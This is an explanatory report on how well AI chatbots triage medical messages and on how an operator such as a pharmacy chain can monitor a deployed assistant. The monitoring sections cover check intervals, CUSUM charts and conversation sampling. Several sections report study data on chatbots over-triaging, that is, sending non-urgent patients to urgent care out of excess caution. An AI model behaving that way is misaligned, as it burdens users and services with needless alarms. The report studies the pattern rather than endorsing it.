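Some of the 16 conditions included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, such remarks raised the share of responses with a shifted rating from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The paper gives an odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a model that adjusts for differences between vignettes. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

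The effect is real but less worrying than it sounds. Some of the remarks were falsely alarming rather than reassuring, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the vignettes with one right answer, the remarks had no significant effect. Neither did race or sex, although the test was too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

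Test results had a larger effect. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the non-urgent cases when given symptoms alone, and 34% when normal test results were added. Customers rarely have blood results when they message a pharmacy, so the symptoms-only test is closer to the chain's situation. In emergencies, test results did not clearly help. ChatGPT Health sent every ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department on symptoms alone, but under-triaged 5 of 16 when it also had blood results, some of which it called reassuring.

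Including normal blood test results in a message also stopped ChatGPT Health from showing a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms-only version but in none of the 16 responses to the version with the test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven suicide scenarios in two versions each, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14. It appeared for one of the six versions in which the patient had a method in mind, and was more reliable when the patient had not thought about a method. In Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", because a person who describes a method is in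 more immediate danger. Seven scenarios are too few to establish that the banner is generally less likely to appear when the risk is higher, but they do show that an operator cannot assume such a banner works because it appeared in response to one trial message.

### The dispute over answer format

ChatGPT Health had to choose a single letter for each patient, whereas users normally get several paragraphs with conditions and caveats. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), David Fraile Navarro of Macquarie University and colleagues examined whether this format had caused the errors. They gave Ramaswamy's published prompts to six leading general-purpose models.

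With the original prompts, the six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 8 of 48 responses (17%). All eight concerned the asthma patient without test results. The contrast with ChatGPT Health's 52% is weaker than it looks, because that rate came from 16 variants of each vignette. Given the same four prompts, ChatGPT Health missed only one emergency.

The replication then varied the wording and the answer format separately. These are the shares of answers within the range that the physicians accepted:

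| | Single letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten in a patient's language | 84.4% | 78.7% |

With the patient's wording, four of the six models scored 4 to 13 points higher when they had to pick a letter, and the two Gemini models scored about the same either way.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) summarises a separate experiment on the asthma emergency that gave a very different result. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recognised the emergency every time in free text, but at most 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter. Two Claude models showed no such drop. Since asthma accounted for most of ChatGPT Health's misses, the answer format may well have inflated the 52%. The size of the effect is uncertain because ChatGPT Health ran on a different model, GPT-5-mini.

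*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* also examines where inside a model the answer format has its effect. Having to answer with a multiple-choice letter might change how the model represents the patient's case, or the representation might stay the same and the error arise when the model converts it into a letter. To separate these explanations, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave three small open models identical case descriptions, with or without a multiple-choice instruction at the end. The models were Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 billion.

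The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", some of which respond to a recognisable subject such as medicine. The medical features were active while the model processed the patient's story, whichever format followed. A simple statistical test on the activity at that stage could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, with no significant difference between formats.

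Just before the model produced its answer letter, the medical features were inactive and the same kind of test worked less well. In the two Gemma models, more than 91% of the measured direct influence on the choice of letter came from features that responded most strongly to the multiple-choice instruction. The problem therefore seems to arise when the model selects its answer. The evidence is correlational and covers only the features that the tool could isolate, so the model's internal representation of the case description may also differ in ways that nobody measured. Liu, Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern with stated costs.

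Even among these three models, the effect of free text varied in direction. On messages in a patient's language, it raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy by 17 points but lowered the larger Gemma's by 10 and Qwen's by 7, though Qwen's drop could be chance. Shuffling the order of the options showed that the models were not just favouring a particular letter.

Free text is also harder to score. The larger Gemma sometimes gave conditional advice, such as going to an emergency department if blood pressure exceeds 180/120, to a same-day clinic if it is 140–180, and to a doctor within two weeks otherwise. This could be sensible for someone with a blood pressure monitor, but the scoring still converted it into a single level of urgency.

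### Models that miss less tend to over-triage more

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of twelve models on 914 cases from vignettes, patient messages, online forums and chatbot conversations. Emergency physicians rated the urgency of most cases, and the rest already had suitable labels. Each model chose a level of urgency for every case and also wrote a normal conversational reply. Another model then judged how urgent the advice in each reply was, and it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

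The table gives results for five of the models on 527 cases with one clear answer. The percentages are shares of all 527 cases, about half of which were emergencies.

| Model | Explicit rating: under-triage | Explicit rating: over-triage | Conversation: under-triage | Conversation: over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 7.7% | 25.6% | 2.5% |
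| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 14.2% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.5% | 5.5% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 31.3% | 35.7% | 2.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest under-triage of all twelve models in explicit ratings, but considerable over-triage. GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage, but more under-triage than any other proprietary model. This may help explain the ChatGPT Health result, since ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other, but Llama made more of both than GPT-5.4 in explicit ratings, so a better model can reduce both.

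All twelve models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation than when they gave an explicit rating. When a model's rating and its conversation disagreed, the conversation conveyed the less urgent level 91% of the time. In emergencies, replies often opened with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and only later listed the reasons to seek emergency care. An operator could address this by making the assistant state the most urgent action first.

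Chatbots leaned much more towards caution in psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, split equally among four levels of urgency. A language model wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. The 15 chatbots made 786 errors, of which 763 were over-triage. They missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. In their explanations, they often recognised a severe deterioration but cited the absence of a standard warning sign, such as suicidal intent or violence.

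Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies generally over-triaged more often. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. The team then worked out a correction for each chatbot's thresholds and applied it to newly worded messages about the same vignettes. Accuracy rose without the chatbots missing more emergencies, though the correction might work less well on new patients.

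The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies, so their stated confidence would not have helped anyone find the misses.

When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the definitions of the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation with a time limit, the chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies, so free text did not cause under-triage in this study. A single sentence may leave no room for the soft opening that Linzmayer and colleagues observed. Two of the study's authors work for Microsoft and own its stock, and a third is a contractor there. Microsoft makes a health chatbot, but its products were not among the 15 tested.

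### Why the studies disagree about the dominant error

"52% of emergencies" is a miss rate, while "763 of 786 errors" is a share of mistakes, and an assistant can do badly on both. On the vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health made 162 errors, 83 of which were over-triage of non-urgent cases. Over-triage was therefore the more common error in that test too, although the missed emergencies were more dangerous.

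| Test | Emergencies under-triaged | Less urgent cases over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues: asthma and ketoacidosis | 52% | 65% (non-urgent only) |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues: four textbook emergencies | 0% | Not applicable |
| Linzmayer and colleagues: 12 models, explicit ratings | Under 1% to 34% | 13% to 84% (non-urgent only) |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues: 15 chatbots, psychiatry | 5.5% | 61% |

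The mix of cases also limits which errors can occur. A model cannot over-triage a patient who belongs at the highest level, or under-triage one who can safely stay at home. The same model will therefore produce more misses and fewer false alarms on a test full of emergencies than on one full of minor complaints. The pharmacy chain would see mostly false alarms because emergencies are rare there.

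Difficulty also varies within each level. ChatGPT Health's results on stroke and on asthma, for example, would support opposite conclusions. Many cases also lack an agreed answer. In *AcuityBench*, the physicians disagreed so much about 217 of the 667 cases they rated that Linzmayer and colleagues analysed those cases separately. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. They agreed less often about the intermediate levels, where the chatbots were also least accurate, so some of the chatbots' "errors" at those levels may be reasonable differences of opinion.

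Error rates also depend on the product built around a model. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the same test used on ChatGPT Health. It under-triaged 25% when it had only symptoms and none when it had test results.

Older language models did not consistently over-triage. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used the cases of 37 emergency-department patients. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15 of them and was never too cautious, while ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe advice for 8 and was too cautious for 1. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that later safety training made chatbots more cautious, but they did not test this.

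### Following a telephone nurse's protocol

An operator can have a model work through a protocol instead of asking it for its own opinion. Telephone nurses follow written guidelines that list questions for each complaint, starting with the signs that call for an ambulance. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system that applies 314 such guidelines to the notes a nurse takes during a call.

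A language model, GPT-5.2, first extracts the caller's age, sex and reason for calling. It then selects the most suitable guideline and answers each of the guideline's questions with yes or no. Ordinary software chooses the most urgent level with a yes answer. A reviewer can trace each recommendation to a particular question, which would be hard with a free-form answer.

The system chose the right course of action in 95% of 566 invented cases, over-triaging 2% and under-triaging 4%. GPT-5.2 on its own was right in 47%, over-triaging 44% and under-triaging 10%. Its score was low partly because the test had 14 categories. When it had to choose among only five broad levels, it scored 67%. When the model received the text of the selected guideline and made its own choice, it scored 90%, so most of the improvement comes from access to the right guideline, and the question-by-question procedure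 adds a smaller amount.

The 95% figure overstates the system's accuracy, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge, because the guidelines' publisher wrote the cases, each to test a particular question in a guideline. On two outside sets of vignettes, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those vignettes had too little detail for a decision without a further question, which the system could not ask.

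It also treats anything the notes omit as absent. This is reasonable if a nurse has already asked about the important signs, but it would be dangerous for the question about two more tablets, which leaves out the earlier doses. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can ask questions or pass the case to a nurse.

### What changes when real people write the messages

The messages in the psychiatric study had a median length of 564 words and were meant to contain every fact needed for the decision. A user might instead send only eight words, such as "Can I take two more of these tablets?" Tests with complete descriptions measure whether a model can interpret the facts, but not whether it notices that one is missing and asks for it.

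Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested language models on 300 messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. Although they searched for messages with emergency keywords, only 26 of the 300 were emergencies. The four best models recognised between 42% and 65% of these and rated the rest as needing review within 24–48 hours, so they advised none of the 26 patients to stay at home or book a routine visit.

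These figures are a rough guide at best. The 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5 is based on only 26 emergencies, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 85%. All four models were small or inexpensive. Another model produced the initial labels, two researchers revised 38% of them, and no clinician confirmed the results. *AcuityBench* gives mixed evidence on whether patients' own words are harder for models than vignettes. In explicit ratings, the twelve models averaged 61% on Reddit posts, compared with 72% on Ramaswamy's vignettes and 60% on an older set of vignettes.

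Zhou and Li also tested whether agreement between two models could identify safe answers. Across five pairs, the models agreed on about 57% to 68% of messages, and the shared answer was correct 54% to 60% of the time. When both models rated a message as urgent but short of an emergency, they were right about a quarter of the time. Agreement on "self-care" was far more reliable. A pharmacy chain might use a second model to help close harmless conversations, but agreement on an "urgent" rating would be poor evidence that the patient could wait.

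A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested how users affect the accuracy of language models' medical advice. According to Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, adults received common medical scenarios and had to decide what care to seek, using either a language model or whatever sources they normally would. The models gave accurate advice about the scenarios on their own, but accuracy fell dramatically when the participants supplied the information.

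The fall occurred partly because participants left out details or misinterpreted the reply, and partly because the models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar descriptions differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues take the trial as a sign that vignettes make assistants look safer than they are. But the participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pressure might describe it more fully or play it down. The vignette studies did not follow patients either, so they don't show how many users went to hospital when told to, or came to harm when told to wait.

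The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors. A newer model will not necessarily miss fewer emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer chatbot from each of four model families. Detection of emergencies rose by 7 and 4 percentage points in two families, stayed the same in one and fell by 4 points in the other.

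## How often to check a deployed assistant

An assistant's error rate can change after it is tested. An update may make it miss more emergencies, the link that passes conversations to staff may break, or its advice on a medicine may go out of date. How long such a fault goes unnoticed depends largely on the monitoring interval, the time between checks that the whole system still works.

### Calculating the best interval

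Checking an assistant more often costs more money but catches faults sooner. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) defines the best schedule as the one with the lowest total of checking costs and expected losses from undetected failures. The calculation is short if the checks are evenly spaced.

Let c be the cost of a check, T the number of days between checks, r the average number of new faults a day, and L the daily loss while a fault is undetected. Checks then cost c/T a day. A fault can start at any moment between two checks, so on average it runs for half an interval before the next check finds it, and costs L × T/2. Adding the two costs gives a daily total of

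c/T + rL(T/2).

This is accurate as long as faults are much rarer than checks. The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rL/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (rL)).

Suppose a pharmacist checks the assistant by sending it test messages and reading the replies, and each check costs the pharmacy chain $200. A new fault appears every 90 days on average, so r is 1/90. If a typical fault is an outdated answer about opening hours that sends 20 customers a day on a wasted trip, at $5 each, L is $100 a day. The best interval between checks is √(2 × 200 × 90 / 100), or about 19 days.

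Now suppose a typical fault stops the assistant from recognising emergencies described in one of its users' less common languages, which causes one extra miss every ten days. At $500,000 per miss, L is $50,000 a day, and the best interval between checks is about 20 hours.

The loss is 500 times larger, but the chain should check only about 22 times as often, because the best checking rate rises with the square root of the loss. Halving the interval doubles the cost of checking but removes only half of the remaining loss, so extra checks soon cost more than they save. If the chain checked 500 times as often, or every 55 minutes, it would spend $5,270 a day on checks to keep its average fault losses at $11 a day. Checking every 20 hours costs $471 a day, split evenly between checks and fault losses.

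The fault described earlier, which added 20 missed emergencies a day, would justify much more frequent checks. It costs $10 million a day, so the best interval between checks is 86 minutes.

The estimate of L does not have to be precise. If the chain overestimates or underestimates it by a factor of four, the interval will be half or twice as long as it should be, and the total cost will be only 25% higher. The fault rate is also uncertain, and for operators who do not know it, Keller worked out a schedule that limits the worst-case cost.

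Some faults develop gradually, for example as customers start asking about new medicines. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) derives a best checking interval for this kind of drift that is also a square root, √(2c / (κq)), where q is the speed of the drift and κ is how costly it is. *The Verification Tax* (2026) uses a simpler rule of checking again once the drift could have exceeded a set tolerance. Its examples give two months for medical AI and 17 hours for financial trading, but they rest on assumed drift rates and leave out the cost of checking.

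A fault keeps causing losses until it is repaired. The serious fault typically goes undetected for 10 hours, which costs about $21,000, and a three-day repair would add another $150,000. The chain would therefore gain more from a quick way to send affected users straight to staff than from extra checks. *Reliability of AI Agents* proves that checks are worth nothing if their findings cannot affect repairs. Stanford Health Care's framework requires each monitoring plan to state who will act on a changed measurement and what they will do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*).

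### When a check misses the fault

The formula assumes that the first check after a fault begins will find it. If each check has an independent probability d of finding it, the average delay rises from T/2 to T(1/d − 1/2). When d is 50%, the delay is three times as long for the same interval. The best interval for the serious fault then falls from 20 hours to 12, and the total cost rises from $471 to $816 a day. A check that cost twice as much but found every fault would reduce the total to $667, so the chain should improve the check before running it more often. One way is to read more conversations each time, which the next section covers.

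Repeated checks are often not independent. If none of the test messages are in the affected language, the chain will miss the fault however often it checks.

Two reports by Anthropic show how long faults can last when tests miss them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes in 2026 that made the company's programming tool worse.

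| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 10 to 18 |
| Default setting reduced the model's reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
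| Model lost its earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less lowered coding quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Unlike the other five problems, the reduced-reasoning setting was a deliberate trade-off, which Anthropic later judged to be wrong. Anthropic was already testing its systems when these problems began, but in 2025 its evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 2026 the instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop. Running the original tests more often would probably have made little difference.

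User reports helped Anthropic isolate the faults, but both times it had trouble telling the first reports from ordinary complaints. A pharmacy chain would get even less help from its assistant's users, who rarely notice the most serious errors.

Operators increasingly use a second AI model to grade an assistant's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that an update to either model can change the scores. Regrading a fixed set of cases will reveal some changes in the grader but cannot show whether the grader is reliable on the cases patients bring now, so the paper recommends that clinicians also review new cases.

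### Checking after an update

The formula treats faults as arriving at random, but many follow a known event. Five of Anthropic's six problems began with a change to its software or settings. The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic then raised this to 16% in the worst hour.

If an update introduces a fault, checking immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled check saves half an interval of losses on average. In the pharmacy example, that is about $21,000 for the serious fault and $950 for the minor one. A $200 check is worthwhile if more than about 1% of updates introduce the serious fault, or more than about 21% introduce the minor one. A check before release costs the same and can prevent the loss entirely. The chain could also give the update to 5% of its users first, which would cut the daily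 loss from any fault by 95%.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes such a policy at Stanford. Stanford's system, ChatEHR, applies language models to patients' records and runs seven automated tasks. For each new task, the team prepares test cases with answers that clinicians have confirmed, then reruns them whenever the supplier updates or withdraws the model. Clinicians can also ask ChatEHR their own questions, and no fixed set of test cases can anticipate all of those, so the team also analyses records of actual use. A pharmacy assistant would need both methods.

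An operator that rents its model may not know when the provider updates it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers can change a model's behaviour without changing the address that customers' software uses to reach it. The paper proposes automatic tests that block an update until the new version passes, but an operator can block only the updates it controls.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often such changes occur. The method is to request a single word, or part of one, and record the probabilities the model gives to the possible choices. Hourly requests to 189 commercial model services over more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. If every service was monitored for the whole period, that is roughly one suspected change per service every 20 months. The pharmacy example assumes much more frequent faults, one every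 90 days, but that figure also covers outdated answers and faults in the chain's own software.

According to the paper, this method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. However, it needs probabilities that many services do not reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them, at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. Neither method shows whether a changed model is better or worse. A chain could run one of them every hour and order the $200 check whenever it detects a change. The chain would still need scheduled checks for faults that no update causes, such as advice that has gone out of date.

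### Control charts and CUSUM

An operator can also track a number that the assistant already produces, such as its daily count of escalations. A control chart, also called a Shewhart chart, plots this number and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from its average. The standard deviation measures ordinary day-to-day variation. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over several days, so it can detect a modest fall that never crosses the control chart's limit.

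To detect a fall, the operator calculates each day how many standard deviations the count is below average and subtracts an allowance, usually 0.5. The operator adds the result to a running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, often 5. On normal days the allowance keeps the total near zero.

JMP, a supplier of statistical software, gives the average time to an alarm for both charts with these settings. If each sample is one day's count, the figures are:

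| Change in the daily count | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 days | 38 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

The standard version of the pharmacy assistant escalates an average of 1,094 conversations a day, 95 of them real emergencies. If cases arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of that average, or about 33. Suppose a fault stops the assistant from escalating 20 of the emergencies each day. The average falls to 1,074, a drop of only 0.6 standard deviations. Even CUSUM would take between two and a half and five and a half weeks to detect the drop, and at least 340 people would go without urgent help in the meantime.

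The chain can do much better by counting only the escalations that staff confirm as emergencies. This count falls from 95 to 75, which is about two standard deviations, and CUSUM detects the fall in about four days. Here is how that might look:

| Day after the fault begins | Confirmed emergencies | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 71 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 78 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 74 | 5.9 (alarm) |

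None of these counts would trigger the control chart, whose lower limit is about 66. Real counts also vary with weekends and flu seasons, so detection would probably take longer than in this example.

A complete failure of the hand-off is much easier to detect. The chain normally escalates about 11 conversations every 15 minutes. If these were spread evenly over the day, 15 minutes with none would occur by chance only about once every two and a half years. The chain should count conversations when they reach staff, because the assistant may record an escalation that never arrives.

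*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures of this kind that radiologists found at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The clinic runs 17 image-analysis programs and checks weekly how many times each one ran. Two weekly counts dropped to zero, one because someone had changed the description attached to scans and the other because of a change in the technical systems. Checking daily would have caused false alarms, because these programs normally ran only about 30 times a week, or four times a day. Even if scans were equally likely on every day of the week, a daily count would be zero by chance about once every two months.

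A more gradual fault in another Mayo program took longer to explain. The program failed more and more often during 2024, but the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%, and each failure looked like a separate problem. The annual review traced the failures to large, finely sliced images, often from new scanners. When the program failed, specialists had to do the work from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44.

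### Detection delay and false alarms

A lower CUSUM limit detects faults sooner but causes more false alarms. If the pharmacy chain lowered its limit from 5 to 4, it would detect the loss of 20 escalations a day in about 3.3 days instead of 4.0, but false alarms would come every 168 days instead of every 465. Even if such a fault occurred only once in ten years, the chain would avoid about 13 missed emergencies in that time and have 14 extra false alarms, which most people would accept.

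*KAISEN* (2026) measured the same trade-off in models that predict patients' risk of disease, after deliberately introducing drift. It compared alarm thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 test runs. Higher thresholds produced fewer false alarms but longer delays, and in some runs they missed the drift entirely. The average delay leaves out these missed cases, so it understates the harm of a higher threshold. In one group of patients, the highest threshold raised no false alarms, but *KAISEN* warns that a degraded model would keep scoring patients until the late alarm came. It recommends no standard setting, because the right one depends on the harm from delay and the work that a false alarm creates.

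An alarm setting that works for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule for detecting drift within long conversations with GPT-4o-mini, then applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A chain that changes its model should also reset its alarm settings.

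### Misses that are over before the next check

Periodic checks can't help the man who asked about antacids if his case was a one-off. Preventing that kind of miss requires detecting the problem during the conversation, for example with a second program that reads each message and reply.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to detect where a language model starts making things up. Counting only the cases caught, its detector raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 31 for a simpler method with the same false-alarm rate. The method might stop an invented dose before the user has read it, but an assistant can miss a heart attack and recommend an antacid without making a false statement. To catch that error, the second program would have to recognise the emergency in the user's message, and periodic checks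 would then have to cover that program too.

### How often organisations check

Published schedules mostly run from weekly to yearly. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends checking the number of alerts weekly, accuracy in different patient groups monthly and calibration quarterly. *Policy Cards* (2025) schedules a review every 14 days for a hypothetical AI agent that handles patient intake, with automatic detectors for events such as a medical warning sign. The Mayo Clinic uses daily automatic alerts for technical failures and also holds weekly and annual reviews.

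Rearranging the interval formula gives the daily loss for which each schedule would be best, L = 2c / (rT²). With the pharmacy chain's figures of $200 a check and one fault every 90 days, the results are:

| Interval | Daily loss for which it is best |
|---|---|
| 7 days | $735 |
| 14 days | $184 |
| 30 days | $40 |
| 90 days | $4.40 |
| 1 year | $0.27 |

A monthly check is therefore reasonable for faults about as costly as outdated opening hours, but far too infrequent for faults that cause missed emergencies. Hospitals do have some reason to check less often, because measuring clinical accuracy can cost much more than $200. At $5,000 a check, a monthly interval would be best for a daily loss of $1,000. Some measurements also have to wait until doctors know what happened to the patients. These reasons apply to full accuracy reviews, but an operator can test its hand-off every day for very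 little money.

Guidelines generally support adjusting the schedule to the risk, but don't specify by how much. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring riskier systems more often, and setting new alarm thresholds every month or quarter and after major changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, updates or sudden changes in performance.

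Many organisations do less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of these did not check continuously for drift. According to a study cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the American regulator, the FDA, include a plan for monitoring after release.

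There is little direct evidence on which interval works best. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested CUSUM charts for monitoring two chest X-ray programs, using past images from two NHS trusts. They set the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a program would report a given abnormality, with a false-alarm probability of about 5%. The programs' outputs were mostly stable and neither supplier released an update during the study, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly the charts would detect a real fault. Several authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

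In the study, data retention put a practical limit on the monitoring interval. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data too late to reanalyse it. Similarly, a pharmacy chain that deletes its assistant's conversations after 30 days but checks them every quarter could no longer read most of the conversations that a fault had affected.

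## How many conversations to review, and which ones

Test messages reveal only the faults somebody thought to test for, so an operator also needs people to read real conversations. The pharmacy chain cannot read all 100,000 a day. It has to choose a review sample, which is a set of finished conversations to read more closely.

A random sample works well for common errors but is slow to find rare ones. Suppose staff read a random 1,000 of each day's 100,000 conversations. If the assistant gives 2,000 customers the wrong holiday hours in one day, about 20 of those answers will be in that day's sample. If it also misses 5 emergencies a day, the sample will include one only about every 20 days, and the assistant will miss about 100 in that time.

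That figure of 100 does not depend on how often misses occur. If staff read a random fraction f of all conversations, an average of 1/f misses occur up to and including the first one they read. If a fault raised the rate to 25 misses a day, the first miss would appear in the sample after about 4 days instead of 20, but still after about 100 misses.

### The rule of three

Suppose staff read n random conversations and find no missed emergencies. If misses occur at a rate r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so staff can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

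To rule out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000, staff need to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a miss, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. That would show only that the assistant misses no more than 10 emergencies a day, when it actually misses five. The chain's 1% sample reaches 30,000 conversations in a month and has a 22% chance of containing none of that month's 150 misses. To rule out more than one miss a day, staff would need to read 300,000 conversations without finding a miss.

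A single miss in the sample raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only 80%, the chain needs to review 37,500 conversations without finding a miss, instead of 30,000. An update to the assistant restarts the count, since the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

### Oversampling risky topics

The chain can find more misses with the same 1,000 readings by concentrating on risky topics. Suppose about 5,000 of the conversations that the assistant does not escalate each day concern health, including questions about products such as antacids. These contain 4 of the 5 misses, and the other 94,000 or so contain 1.

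If staff read 900 health conversations and 100 others a day, they will find a miss about every day and a half. However, health conversations are then overrepresented in the sample, so staff have to weight the results. Each health conversation they read stands for 5,000 / 900, or about 5.6 conversations, and each of the others stands for 940. Suppose they find 22 misses in 30 days, all in the health group. The weighted estimate is 22 × 5.6 / 30, or about 4 missed emergencies a day. Without weights, they would estimate 73 a day, because they would apply the rate of 22 misses in 30,000 readings to all of the chain's conversations.

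This leaves the other group poorly covered. Staff have read only 3,000 of its conversations, so by the rule of three it could still contain up to 94 misses a day. Finding just one would raise the estimate by 31 a day. The table compares three ways of dividing the work:

| Daily readings | Misses found in 30 days | Typical error in the estimated number of daily misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 1.5 | 4.1 |
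| 300 health, 700 other | 7 | 2.6 |
| 900 health, 100 other | 22 | 5.7 |

The heaviest oversampling finds the most misses but gives the least accurate estimate of how many there are. For rare errors, the estimate is most accurate when each group's share of the readings is proportional to the square root of the product of its conversations and its misses, which here gives a split of roughly 300 and 700. The 900–100 split is better for a chain that wants examples of faults to repair, and the 300–700 split is better for one that has to report its miss rate.

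### Reading the conversations that the assistant cleared

Staff already see the 1,094 conversations that the assistant escalates each day. None of these can be a miss, because a miss is an emergency that the assistant did not escalate. An operator that reviewed only these conversations could count false alarms, but its records would contain no missed emergencies, even if the assistant had missed some.

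The cleared conversations most likely to be misses are those the assistant rated just below the escalation threshold. But it may have given the conversation with the man who asked about antacids a very low rating, so staff also need to choose some conversations by criteria unrelated to the assistant's rating.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, ran into this problem when checking an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged overconfident answers to clinical questions. Physicians first checked two sets of answers selected using the judge's labels, but these contained too few unsafe answers to measure how many the judge missed. Afrasyab then ignored the labels and selected 72 answers by how incomplete the question was and what instructions the model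 had received. Physicians rated 9% of the answers they could assess as unsafe, compared with roughly 2% to 7% in the earlier sets. The pharmacy chain could similarly select conversations by the medicine or product a customer mentions.

### Planting test cases

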